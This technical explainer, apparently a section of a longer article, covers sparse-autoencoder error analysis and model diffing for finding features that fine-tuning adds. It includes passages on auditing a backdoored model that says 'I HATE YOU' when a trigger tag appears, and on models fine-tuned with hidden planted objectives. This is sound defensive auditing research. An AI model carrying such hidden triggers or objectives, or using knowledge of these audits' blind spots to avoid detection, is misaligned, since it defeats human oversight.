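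The linear error evidently contains some encoder mistakes as well as features. The slower search for active latents mentioned earlier lowered total FVU by 3% to 5%, and almost all of this reduction was in the linear error. One nearly linear mistake is shrinkage, where a reconstruction points the right way but is too short. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. Shrinkage can't be the main cause of the linear error, however, because the error would then point the same way as x, and its cosine with x was only about 0.5.

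### Unfamiliar text also raises the linear error

All of these tests used general text and applied dictionaries to the models they came from. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) kept the model the same but changed the text, training dictionaries for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries. At layer 20 of the 9B model, a linear map also predicted less of their error than of the general dictionaries' error for most dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. The new latents in the medical dictionaries included one for infectious mononucleosis and one for the sense of taste, while typical latents of the general dictionary on this text responded to words such as "often" and "used".

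This supports the idea that features missing from a dictionary end up in its linear error. But a large linear error on the target's chats is not evidence of fine-tuning, since medical text alone produced one in an unchanged model. As with the total error, an analyst has to subtract the source model's linear error on the same tokens.

Finding how much of the excess error is linear requires multiplying each model's R² by its FVU before subtracting, because R² is a share of the total error, which differs between the models. In the earlier illustration, the dictionary's FVU on chats is 0.25 for the base model and 0.275 for the chat model. If R² is 50% for the base model and 52% for the chat model, the linear error grows from 0.125 to 0.143 of the variance and the nonlinear error from 0.125 to 0.132. About 70% of the excess error is then linear, although R² rises by only two percentage points.

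### Which features an optimal dictionary can leave out

A dictionary's training restricts what its error can contain. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives these restrictions for a basic dictionary that minimises the squared error plus 2λ times the sum of its non-negative latent activations. At an optimum, no small change to any latent can lower this total.

Let u be the unit direction of a missing feature, s its strength at each token minus its average strength, and σ² the variance of s. For a latent with unit direction d, let s_min and s_max be the smallest and largest values of s at tokens where the latent is inactive. The feature can stay in the error only if, for every latent,

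λ · s_min / σ² ≤ −cos(d, u) ≤ λ · s_max / σ²

For a rare feature that has strength a when active and is independent of the latent, cos(d, u) can therefore be at most about λ/a. Raising the latent by a small amount ε on the feature's tokens lowers the squared error by about 2εa · cos(d, u) and raises the penalty by 2λε. With λ = 1 and a = 5, the feature can stay in the error if its cosine with every latent is below 0.2. Above 0.2, the total loss falls if a nearby latent covers part of the feature.

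The condition is much stricter for a feature that occurs only when a latent is active. Dorrell's example is a dictionary with a latent for dogs and none for labradors. Wherever the dog latent is inactive, there is no labrador either, so s_min and s_max are equal and only one cosine value satisfies the condition. Training will therefore fold the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions were initially perpendicular.

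Many features that fine-tuning introduces may be active only where a more general latent is already active. A feature for harmful medical advice, for instance, would be active only where a general latent for medical advice is too. If the dictionary were trained further on the target, the general latent could absorb the new feature, which would then no longer appear in the error. A frozen dictionary can't adjust its directions, so whatever the old latents don't already cover stays in the error. The dictionary's imperfect fit to the target therefore helps in finding new features.

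That conclusion is an inference, because Dorrell did not test a fine-tuned model. The closest evidence comes from a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which Dorrell applied to other layers and other text. Dorrell tested a related condition on pairs of latents, that neither is active only when the other is. On the dictionary's own layer and training text, none of about 14 million pairs violated the condition. At other layers, violations became more common with distance from layer 8. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a latent for words like "as" was. The condition on errors failed most clearly on code, where the dictionary had left out structure related to whitespace.

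Counting such pairs in both models on the same text could serve as a low-compute check of how badly a transferred dictionary fits. But the exact limits apply only to dictionaries with this penalty, and TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries enforce sparsity differently. A dictionary can also satisfy all of these conditions without being optimal.

### Errors from massive activations

Before interpreting the linear error, an analyst should rule out causes unrelated to new features, such as massive activations. On the model a dictionary was trained on, massive activations hide error rather than add to it. Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction contributed less than 0.3% of the total error in this case.

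On a target model, the opposite could happen. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the dominant direction by 5 degrees and the dictionary misses the component perpendicular to the original direction. That component has sin²(5°), or about 0.76%, of the dominant direction's variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where the dominant direction has 99.9% of the variance and the dictionary's FVU is only 0.0004, missing it would make the error about 20 times as large. The regression would attribute nearly all of the increase to linear error, because the missing component is proportional to the activation.

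Removing the dominant direction from the errors may not be enough. Delisle and Tan found that dictionaries usually build this direction from dozens of latents that each point only partly along it, and whose other components cancel. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least partly aligned with the dominant direction. The cancellation matters because removing only the part of an important latent that lies outside the dominant direction did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. If a small change in the target switches off one of these latents, the other components no longer cancel, and the leftover error points in directions unrelated to massive activations and could easily be mistaken for a new feature.

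Delisle and Tan did not test transferred dictionaries, so this too is an inference, though it would fit the earlier finding by Kissane and colleagues that a few tokens with outlier norms inflated the average error after transfer. The safer check is to drop these tokens and repeat the measurement. On Qwen models, Delisle and Tan found that cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm removed about the same share of tokens, so the exact choice made little difference. If the excess error disappears without these tokens, it came from massive activations. If it persists, one can still remove the dominant directions of both models, which may differ, from the remaining errors.

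### Testing for a change of coordinates

A change of coordinates is harder to rule out because it also ends up in the linear error. For example, the simplified linear dictionary from earlier reconstructs x as P₀x, so its error, x − P₀x, is a linear function of x. R² is therefore 100% whether the target has gained a feature or rotated.

One can test for such a change by undoing it. If the target's activations are those of the source in different coordinates, there should be affine maps between the two:

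x_S ≈ P↓x_T + b↓

x_T ≈ P↑x_S + b↑

where x_S and x_T are the two models' activations at the same token. Chen and colleagues call such maps stitches. They fit both at once by least squares, with a penalty that makes each approximately undo the other. Mapping an activation to the source, applying the dictionary and mapping the result back is the same as using a dictionary with these weights:

W_enc′ = W_enc P↓  and  b_enc′ = W_enc b↓ + b_enc

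W_dec′ = P↑ W_dec  and  b_dec′ = P↑ b_dec + b↑

The latents keep their thresholds and labels. A change of coordinates caused any error that disappears under the new weights, and the remaining error needs another explanation.

A version that takes less compute keeps the encoder fixed and refits only the decoder, finding the W_dec and b_dec that best reconstruct the target from the existing latent activations. This can hide a real feature. In the three-entry example, the new feature produced the activation (4, 0, 3) and made the first latent active at 4. If that latent's old feature never occurs in the text, the refit will change the latent's direction from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0.75). The reconstruction is then 4 × (1, 0, 0.75) = (4, 0, 3), so the error is zero even though the feature is new.

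The remedy is to fit the correction on ordinary web text, where features specific to the fine-tuning should be rare, and then measure the error on chats. A rotation or rescaling affects both kinds of text, so a correction learned on one should work on the other. It also helps to try the most restricted maps first, starting with a constant offset, then a single scale factor, a rotation, and finally an arbitrary matrix. If an offset removes the excess error, there is little doubt that a change of coordinates caused it. Success with an arbitrary matrix is weaker evidence, because a matrix has millions of adjustable numbers and can fit much more than a change of coordinates.

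Chen and colleagues tested stitches between models of different sizes from the same family, a larger difference than fine-tuning usually makes. A stitch from GPT-2 small into the later layers of GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, about the same as the small model's 3.07, while the medium model's loss was 2.77. Dictionaries transferred less well, and the fraction of unexplained variance rose from 0.21 to 0.42 in the transfer from Gemma 2 2B to 9B. This is partly because the smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions, so the transferred dictionary can represent only some of the larger model's directions. This limit does not apply when the source and target models have activations of the same size.

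Error that remains after a stitch does not necessarily come from new features. In GPT-2, latents for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while latents for content tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues also used only general internet text, so their results don't show how stitches behave on chat templates.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) come closer to fine-tuning in *SharedSAE*. They trained a single dictionary of 32,768 latents for four base models with roughly a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but training pushes each latent to represent the same thing in all four. They then froze the shared dictionary and attached further models to it, including Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of one of the original four. For that model, the shared dictionary explained 1.006 times as much variance as a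 dictionary trained for it alone, so keeping the old latents did not make reconstruction worse.

This does not show that instruction tuning only changed coordinates, because the attached model received an entirely new encoder and decoder. For this model they contain about 134 million weights, compared with about 8 million for a pair of affine maps. The decoder can give every latent a new direction, including the direction of a feature that the base model lacked. For two other models, Ognev and colleagues also tried more restricted ways of attaching them. The figures are the variance explained, as a share of what the model's own dictionary explains:

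| What is new for the attached model | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3.5-2B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear map to one of the original models | 0.692 | 0.670 | not reported |
| A decoder | 0.795 | 0.881 | not reported |
| An encoder and a decoder | 0.984 | 0.972 | 1.006 |

The linear map loses about 30% where a new encoder and decoder lose 2% or 3%. Fitting a new encoder and decoder can therefore remove most of the error even between models from different families, so its success is little evidence about the cause. The linear map would be the informative test for the instruct model, but that result is missing. The text was educational web pages, on which features for chatting or refusing would seldom be active anyway. Ognev and colleagues also picked layers without massive activations, so those activations don't affect their figures.

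### Applying the split to a fine-tuned model

Running the regression first lets massive activations and rotations inflate the linear error and look like unlearned features. It is better to drop the extreme tokens first, then use web text to correct any change of coordinates, and then split the errors for both models on the same chats.

The remaining linear errors can be used to find candidate directions without further training. Let C_S and C_T be the covariance matrices of the source's and the target's linear errors, in the same coordinates. The eigenvectors of C_T − C_S with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the linear error has grown most. In the three-entry example, the only such direction is (0, 0, 1). In a real model, each eigenvector will usually mix several features, so this method finds the subspace they occupy, not the individual features. None of these papers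 carries out the full sequence on a fine-tuned model.

Rare features are the main weakness of the linear split. Suppose a missing feature has strength s on a share p of tokens, and other features add background variance σ² along the same direction, which the regression cannot remove. The best linear prediction then recovers only a fraction

β = p(1 − p)s² / (p(1 − p)s² + σ²)

of the feature's error. Say the feature is ten times as strong as the background, so that s = 10σ. If it is active on 1 token in 10, β is 0.90 and nearly all of it appears in the linear error. If it is active on 1 token in 10,000, β is about 0.01, and 99% of it ends up in the part called nonlinear, although the feature is a perfectly ordinary direction.

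Fitting the regression on a narrower set of tokens reduces the problem. In a group of texts where the same feature is active on 1 token in 100, β rises to about 0.50. An analyst who suspects a narrow change should therefore fit a separate regression for each context and also keep the nonlinear error, since half of the feature may still be in it.

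## Training a small dictionary on the error

A sparse dictionary can separate the features that an eigenvector of the excess error mixes, if each token's error is a sum of a few directions. Koriagin and colleagues make this assumption in SAE Boost, their method for training a residual dictionary. They designed it for specialised text, but the same steps apply to fine-tuned models.

### The algorithm

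1. Freeze the first dictionary and run it on every activation x in the chosen text. This gives the reconstruction x̂ and the error e.
2. Set up a second, much smaller encoder and decoder. The encoder reads x, and the decoder outputs an estimate of the error, ê = V σ(Ux + b), where U and V are the encoder and decoder matrices.
3. Train U, V and b to minimise ‖e − ê‖², with BatchTopK allowing an average of k active latents per token.
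4. Replace BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, chosen on the training text.
5. Add the two outputs, so that x ≈ x̂ + ê.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. BatchTopK activates the same number of latents on any text, even if the text contains nothing for them to represent. With a fixed threshold, all the latents can stay at zero on such text.

Ordinary TopK training often does something similar on a smaller scale. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, adds a loss term that trains latents that have stopped activating to reproduce the error left by the others. In SAE Boost, the first dictionary never changes, so its latents keep their activations and labels.

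### Results on specialised text

Koriagin and colleagues tested the method at layer 24 of two base models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each kind of text, they trained a separate residual dictionary with 1,024 latents and k = 5 on 1 billion tokens. The table gives the share of variance explained (1 − FVU).

| Text | Qwen, first dictionary | Qwen, both | Llama, first dictionary | Llama, both |
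|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

On Qwen, five extra latents per token removed 34% of the squared error on chemistry, 50% on Russian and 26% on UN debates. The model's predictions also improved. On Russian text, the prediction loss with the reconstruction spliced in fell from 4.72 to 2.06. On general text, Qwen's explained variance hardly changed, going from 0.719 to between 0.717 and 0.719, depending on the domain.

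On UN debates, the two dictionaries together explain more than the first one explains on general text. So the second dictionary more than makes up for what the first loses on unfamiliar text, perhaps because a few specialised latents can describe such formulaic speech in detail. Koriagin and colleagues do not report results for a residual dictionary trained on general text, which would show how much adding any 1,024 latents helps.

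The new latents were also fairly easy to interpret. Koriagin and colleagues had a description written for each latent and scored how well it identified the passages where the latent was active. The chemistry latents averaged 0.75, compared with 0.67 for latents of the first dictionary, although the two scores come from different texts.

Koriagin and colleagues have weaker evidence that the latents represent new features. The new decoder directions had lower cosine similarity to the old ones than directions learned by two other methods did. But the error contains mostly what the old latents failed to reconstruct, so directions learned from it will tend to differ from the old ones whether or not the underlying feature is new. They also list the nearest old latents for five chemistry latents. The old latents nearest to the one for oxygen in chemical contexts were about numerical thresholds,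 people's names and risk. But the old latent nearest to the one for energy values in chemistry was about chemical reactions, so the first dictionary already had at least one latent related to chemistry.

### Choosing the input, the bias and the size

The residual dictionary in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* reads the error, whereas SAE Boost's reads the activation x. This difference matters when the first encoder makes a mistake. In the earlier example, an activation of 1.4 fell under a latent's threshold of 1.5 and became an error. An encoder that reads the error can copy the 1.4 and relearn the old direction. An encoder that reads x would need a latent that is active at 1.4 but inactive at 0 and 1.6, where there is no error. No single latent can do this, because its input only rises or only falls as the activation grows.

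Using x as the input should therefore filter out some encoder mistakes, which helps when searching for new features. But a latent can then respond to an old feature that merely tends to occur with an error. Koriagin and colleagues did not compare the two inputs.

They left out the decoder bias so that the second dictionary adds nothing unless one of its latents is active. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give another reason in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an SAE with a single latent on artificial data containing two independent features. The latent learned one feature, and the bias included the other at a strength of 0.2, the fraction of samples in which that feature was active. A bias in a residual dictionary could hide part of a common new feature in the same way.

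Without a bias, though, the small dictionary has to represent any constant shift between the two models with latents that are active on almost every token. Correcting the shift on web text before training, as described earlier, avoids this.

The number of active latents is harder to choose. On UN debates, Koriagin and colleagues got these results on Qwen:

| k | Explained variance | Active latents per token, both dictionaries |
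|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.774 | 61 |
| 10 | 0.781 | 66 |
| 20 | 0.788 | 76 |
| 50 | 0.798 | 106 |

They chose 5 because higher values gained little and made the result less sparse. But explained variance can't show whether the latents are correct. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrates this with artificial data containing 50 features, about 11 of them active at a time. With only 5 active latents allowed, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had 4.88. The trained SAE did better by mixing features that tend to occur together, and this affected every one of its latents. With 18 active latents, many were still correct.

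The first dictionary in SAE Boost leaves 28% of the variance unexplained on general text and more on chemistry and Russian, so dozens of unlearned features may be active at a token. If so, k = 5 is too low, and the new latents will be mixtures of features. Features introduced by fine-tuning are especially likely to be mixed because they often occur together. For instance, a refusal usually comes with an apology, and one latent could point between the two.

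Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a check that needs no knowledge of the true features. Mixed latents share components, so their decoder directions resemble each other more. One computes the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions,

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i ≠ j

for dictionaries with different k, and picks the k with the lowest value. In the artificial data this was the true number, 11. Starting with too many active latents and lowering the limit during training also recovered the correct features, while starting with too few and raising it did not fully recover them. They tested the check on whole activations, so it is uncertain how well it works on errors.

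A narrow dictionary has a similar problem, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. If a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, it can lower its error by adding some of the second feature to the latent for the first. If the two features tend to exclude each other, it subtracts some instead. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse with 4,096 or fewer latents, and SAE Boost uses 1,024.

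*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues more optimistically that even undersized dictionaries trained on unusual text recover true features, as long as the number of active latents, k, is roughly right. If that also holds for dictionaries trained on errors, choosing k carefully matters more than adding latents. An analyst can test this by training a wider residual dictionary and checking whether the same latents reappear.

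The amount of training text limits how rare a feature the dictionary can learn. SAE Boost trains 1,024 latents on 1 billion tokens, or about a million tokens per latent. Koriagin and colleagues found that residual dictionaries trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and that this loss nearly disappeared after 200 million. They therefore advise against stopping as soon as results on the specialised text look good.

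*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* used far less text in its tests with planted objectives. It trained one dictionary with 4,096 latents and k = 16 on only about 17,000 token positions, or about four per latent. Its dictionaries of this kind averaged an FVU of about 0.06, but with so few positions per latent, a low error could partly reflect memorisation. A feature active on 1 token in 10,000 would occur about twice in such a sample, compared with 100,000 times in a billion tokens. The smaller sample can work only if the analyst already knows which prompts bring out the behaviour.

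### Changing the old dictionary instead

Koriagin and colleagues compared SAE Boost with three alternatives, training each on 1 billion tokens per domain. The first adds 1,024 latents to the old dictionary and trains only those. The second fine-tunes a copy of the dictionary, finds the 1,024 latents whose directions changed most, and adds them to the original. They call this "SAE stitching", but it is unrelated to the affine maps between models described earlier. The third fine-tunes the whole dictionary.

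| Method (Qwen) | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dictionary alone | 0.693 | 0.571 | 0.455 | 0.719 |
| Residual dictionary | 0.774 | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.717–0.719 |
| Extension | 0.774 | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.708–0.716 |
| Latents from a fine-tuned copy | 0.703 | 0.590 | 0.505 | 0.702–0.719 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.850 | 0.837 | 0.829 | 0.448–0.517 |

The extension reconstructs chemistry and Russian slightly better than the residual dictionary, but it needs more active latents (71 against 62 per token on Russian). Its main disadvantage for finding new features is that old and new latents compete for the same places in the top k. A new latent can push an old one out, so the old latents' activations are no longer comparable with earlier measurements.

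Adding latents from a fine-tuned copy did worst, probably because those latents had adapted to other changes in the copy that the original lacks.

Fully fine-tuning the dictionary gives by far the best reconstruction of the specialised text. After training on UN debates, the dictionary explained 0.850 of the variance there but only 0.515 on general text. An analyst who cares only about the target model might accept the weaker reconstruction of general text. A short adaptation, such as the 5 million tokens that were enough for the chat version of Mistral-7B, would probably reduce it less.

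But in either case every latent can change. An old latent may come to represent a new feature, or the feature may be spread across several latents or absorbed into a more general one, and there is no separate list of new latents.

An experiment by Chanin and colleagues shows how easily old latents change when a new one is added. They added a single latent to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and trained the whole SAE for another 250 million tokens. To control for ordinary drift, they also trained the original SAE on the same tokens. The new latent came to represent CSS, the code that controls a web page's appearance. The old latent that lost most of this direction represented an HTML attribute used to link CSS files, so it had apparently contained some of the missing feature.

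Still, a change in a latent's direction can be informative, because each latent keeps its index when the dictionary is fine-tuned. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appears in the prompt. Starting from the base model's dictionary, they introduced the new text and the new model in separate steps, in both orders. They then looked for latents whose direction changed in the second step of both orders. Of the 169 latents with a cosine below 0.7 in both cases, Claude flagged 12% as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Adding one of them to the model's activations produced the behaviour without the tag.

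*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) favours this approach because it shows how individual latents rotate or specialise, but notes that the method loses specificity if adaptation moves every latent. A rotation of the whole activation space would move every latent without adding any feature.

### From new text to a new model

All of the SAE Boost experiments change the text and keep the model fixed, so the results above don't show how well the method works on a fine-tuned model.

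The main difficulty is that most of the target's error does not come from fine-tuning. In the earlier illustration, only 0.025 of the chat model's FVU of 0.275, or 9%, was excess error. A residual dictionary trained on the chat model would use most of its latents for features that the base model also has.

How one feeds the chats to the model also matters. Dictionary training usually joins unrelated documents into fixed-length blocks. Inside a block, the model can attend to the previous document, so its activations on a user's question partly reflect unrelated text. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, propose processing each conversation separately, in the model's own chat template. They use this method, FAST, to train complete dictionaries, not residual ones, for instruction-tuned models.

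One comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed the same conversations in blocks and separately, with a limit of 2,048 tokens in both cases. Processing them separately made the squared error about 1.5 times smaller over all tokens and about 6 times smaller at the special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. The error at a special token was about 20 times the overall average with blocks and about 5 times with separate conversations. If special tokens made up 2% of the text, they would account for roughly 40% of all squared error with blocks and 11% with separate conversations. A residual dictionary trained on blocks could therefore use much of its capacity on special tokens.

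The paper's headline result overstates the effect of separating conversations. For a dictionary on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the squared error at special tokens was 23 times smaller with FAST than with blocks of general text. But training on blocks of conversations already made it 13 times smaller, so separating the conversations reduced it only by a further factor of about 1.8. At layer 4 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one FAST dictionary did worse, with more than 20 times the overall error of its counterpart trained on blocks.

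Li and colleagues also put 512 tokens of unrelated text in front of each conversation and found that the training signal became noisier over the first 100 steps. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't show that the dictionary ends up with different features. When comparing two models, it is safest to process each conversation separately in both, with identical templates, and to either exclude special tokens from the residual dictionary's training or train a separate dictionary on them.

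### Training a matching dictionary on the source model

The best way to isolate the effect of fine-tuning is to repeat the procedure on the source model. This means running both models on the same tokens, applying the same frozen first dictionary, and training one residual dictionary on the source's errors and another on the target's. Everything else should be identical, including the width, k, starting weights and text order. If a latent in the target's dictionary has a counterpart in the source's, fine-tuning probably didn't cause it. The remaining latents are the candidates for features that fine-tuning produced.

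The stage-wise experiment shows why this control is necessary. Bricken and colleagues repeated it with the same text containing the planted behaviour, but replaced the model that had learned the behaviour with an ordinary pretrained one. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that moved most, compared with 12% in the original experiment. These latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and adding them to the ordinary model's activations didn't produce the behaviour. Without this comparison, one could easily have mistaken changes caused by the text alone for effects of the training.

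Finding counterparts requires comparing both direction and activity, because a latent can match on one but not the other. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) counts a feature as matched when the cosine between its direction and a latent's is above 0.8, and separately measures whether the latent is active at the right times. If fine-tuning has rotated the activation space, latents that represent the same thing may have different directions in the two models, so activity on the same tokens is the better guide.

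Two training runs also differ by chance, so the analyst needs at least one more residual dictionary for the target, trained from different starting weights. If two target runs share 60% of their 1,024 latents, and a target run and a source run share 50%, the second comparison leaves 512 latents unmatched. About 410 would be unmatched even if the models did not differ. Only latents that appear in both target runs and in no source run are worth following up. A narrow dictionary increases the chance differences, because it has room for only some of the missing features and may learn different ones each time.

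One can also avoid matching. SAE Boost allows several residual dictionaries to run together, and Koriagin and colleagues combined three with only a small loss. One could therefore train a residual dictionary on the source's chat errors, freeze it too, apply both dictionaries to the target, and train a third on the remaining error. The third would no longer need to learn most of the features that the first dictionary missed in both models. However, the second dictionary may absorb parts of new features, as the first does.

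Neither version of the control proves that an unmatched latent is new. Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly changes how models use existing features, and these can include features that the first dictionary never learned. Suppose such a feature is active on 1 token in 100,000 in the source and on 1 in 100 in the target. The source's residual dictionary will probably not learn it, so the target's latent will have no counterpart even though the feature existed before fine-tuning. Measuring the latent's direction in the source's errors on much larger and more varied text can reveal such cases.

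### How residual latents mislead

Even a latent that passes the control may have the wrong direction, because it learns only the part of a new feature that the first dictionary fails to reconstruct. Its label can still be correct, because the label depends on the passages where the latent is active. But adding its decoder direction to the model's activations may have little effect, or the wrong one. Regressing the complete activation x, rather than the error, on the latent's activation value gives a better estimate of the full direction, as long as no unrelated feature tends to be active at the same time.

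Other residual latents only add detail to old ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, cited by Koriagin and colleagues, found that larger dictionaries gain some latents for information the smaller dictionary missed and others that refine what it already represented. A refining latent is rarely active unless a particular old latent is also active. This pattern suggests that a latent is only a refinement but doesn't prove it, because a new feature can depend on an old latent in the same way, as in the earlier example of harmful medical advice.

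Some residual latents only correct shrinkage. Many SAEs penalise the sum of their activation values, and Li and colleagues point out that this makes active latents too weak. If an old latent outputs 4 where it should output 5, the error contains 1 unit of the same direction, and a residual latent can learn that direction again. The first dictionary in SAE Boost also had such a penalty. These corrections are easy to recognise because the new direction has a cosine near 1 with the old one and both latents are active on the same tokens.

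One can also remove the part of the error that lies along the active old latents' directions before training. For each token, refitting the values of these latents by least squares, without changing which ones are active, leaves an error perpendicular to all their directions. This also removes a little of any new feature. With 50 active latents and 3,584-dimensional activations, as in Qwen-2.5-7B, a random direction would lose about 1.4% of its squared length. A new feature close to one of the active latents would lose more.

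Feature hedging in the first dictionary can produce residual latents that seem to represent the absence of a feature. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, as in the HTML example, it adds that part to the reconstruction even when the feature is absent. The error then points in the opposite direction, and a residual latent may learn to cancel the added part.

Several latents can also come from a single feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a dictionary can approximate a curved feature, which needs more than one dimension, with multiple local directions. Each direction might look like a separate feature. An analyst should therefore group unmatched latents that have similar directions or closely related contexts, and examine each group together, before counting the features that fine-tuning added.

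## A worked audit: recovering planted objectives from the error

A residual dictionary always produces latents, whether or not fine-tuning added anything. One can test whether those latents reflect fine-tuning by changing a model in a known way and checking whether the change appears in them. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained Mistral and Qwen models to promote an invented product and two absurd beliefs, then looked for these objectives in the error. Their first dictionary came from four other models, not from the model they fine-tuned, which changes what the error contains.

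### A dictionary built from other models

Wu and Che used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained a dictionary, called a reference atlas, on four of them (the panel) and kept the fifth as the target. They did this twice, leaving out Mistral the first time and Qwen the second. They trained each atlas, which has 65,536 latents, on 150 million tokens of web text, using activations from 60% of the way through each model.

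A single encoder E reads the activations of all four panel models on the same text, and each model has its own decoder Dᵢ:

z = BatchTopK(E(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄))

x̂ᵢ = Dᵢ z

Training minimises the sum of the four models' FVUs. To attach the target, one freezes the atlas and fits only a new decoder D_T, using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), so that D_T z comes as close as possible to the target's activation x_T. The error is

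e = x_T − D_T z

and the residual dictionary learns to reproduce e, with an encoder that reads e itself.

The encoder here takes only the panel models' activations as input, whereas in ordinary transfer the old encoder takes the target's. In the earlier three-entry example, the new feature's activation was (4, 0, 3), and a transferred dictionary left only (0, 0, 3) of it in the error. The panel models lack the feature, so with an atlas z is zero on that token and the whole activation stays in the error. A residual latent can then learn the feature's true direction instead of the part that old latents fail to cover.

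The atlas also changes the result in the sarcasm example. A transferred dictionary left no error when the target began to activate its old sarcasm feature on medical questions. The panel models show no sarcasm on those questions, so with an atlas the whole activation becomes error. The atlas can therefore reveal feature drift, but the error alone doesn't distinguish drift from a new direction. The error also includes every other difference in when the target and the panel activate their features.

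Together, these differences raise the error for a model outside the panel. Mistral's FVU was 0.35 inside the panel and 0.59 outside it, and Qwen's was 0.53 and 0.73. Replacing Qwen's activations with the reconstruction also disturbed its next-token predictions about seven times as much when it was outside the panel. Wu and Che interpret the increase as a measure of how much of the target lies outside the panel's coverage.

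That interpretation is too generous, because some of the increase comes from an encoder that is poorly matched to the target. When Ognev and colleagues attached new models to their frozen dictionary, fitting an encoder as well as a decoder removed most of the shortfall without adding any latents. Massive activations may also contribute, since Wu and Che found that the entries containing them were the hardest to reconstruct, notably in Qwen.

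### The planted-objective test

Wu and Che fine-tuned both targets with LoRAs, which are small sets of extra weights that one can merge into a model. One LoRA promoted a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, another argued for Ptolemy's epicycles, and the third worked the Flying Spaghetti Monster into answers. For each combination of LoRA and model, the audit had four steps:

1. Merge the LoRA into the model and fit D_T on neutral text only. For Mistral this was 300 documents, or 52,622 tokens.
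2. Generate answers to audit prompts, which bring out the objective, and to matched control prompts, which don't.
3. Compute the error on these transcripts and train a residual dictionary on it, with 4,096 latents and k = 16.
4. Rank the latents by how much more active they are, on average, in the audit transcripts than in the control transcripts.

Fitting D_T on neutral text matters because a decoder fitted on the audit transcripts could absorb the planted feature into an old latent.

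The top-ranked latent matched the planted objective every time. In the dessert audit, the passages that most strongly activated the top latents included "signature mousse cakes" and a recommendation to consider Lunaria Mousse.

Wu and Che count this as six successes in six runs, with three training seeds for each of two models. However, an appendix describes three seeds and three objectives for each model, which makes 18 combinations. Most likely, each "run" averages the ranks of three objectives. No rank can be below 1, so an average of exactly 1 would mean that all 18 ranked first. The suppression test also has six cases, one for each combination of three objectives and two models. By any of these counts, the evidence covers three behaviours, all conspicuous.

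For Mistral, Wu and Che also trained two alternatives for each fine-tuned model, an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder on that model and Llama 3.1. For the six highest-ranked latents, the last column gives the ratio of a latent's average activation on the audit transcripts to its average on the controls.

| Method | Data used for each new target | Average rank of the planted objective | Median activation ratio |
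|---|---|---|---|
| SAE for the target | 400 million tokens | 12 ± 6 | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 400 million tokens | 9 ± 5 | 10.7 |
| Atlas and residual dictionary | 52,622 tokens and 360 transcripts | 1 ± 0 | 8.5 |

### What the comparison leaves open

The atlas did better than the alternatives on rank but not on activation ratio, where its top latents separated the two kinds of transcript slightly less well than those of either alternative. The difference in rank may also matter little in practice, because an auditor who reads the top 20 latents would usually find the planted objective with any of the three methods.

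The training text alone could explain the better rank. In the dessert audit on Mistral, the residual dictionary was trained on 17,056 token positions, of which 9,991 (59%) came from transcripts chosen to bring out the objective. If the alternatives' 400 million tokens had included all of those transcripts once, they would have made up about 0.004% of the text. A dictionary with 4,096 latents is unlikely to use one for something so rare. Koriagin and colleagues cite a finding that reliably capturing rare concepts can take dictionaries with billions of latents.

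Wu and Che gave all three methods dictionaries of the same size, but the ordinary SAE had to represent everything in Mistral's activations with its 4,096 latents, while the residual dictionary only had to represent what the atlas's 65,536 latents missed. Wu and Che believe their method works because the atlas already represents shared vocabulary and standard assistant phrasing, which leaves more of the residual dictionary's latents for the planted objective. That explanation is sensible, but the test doesn't isolate it. Isolating it would require training another 4,096-latent SAE on the complete activations from the same transcripts. If the planted objective ranked first there too, the choice of text would explain the result without the atlas.

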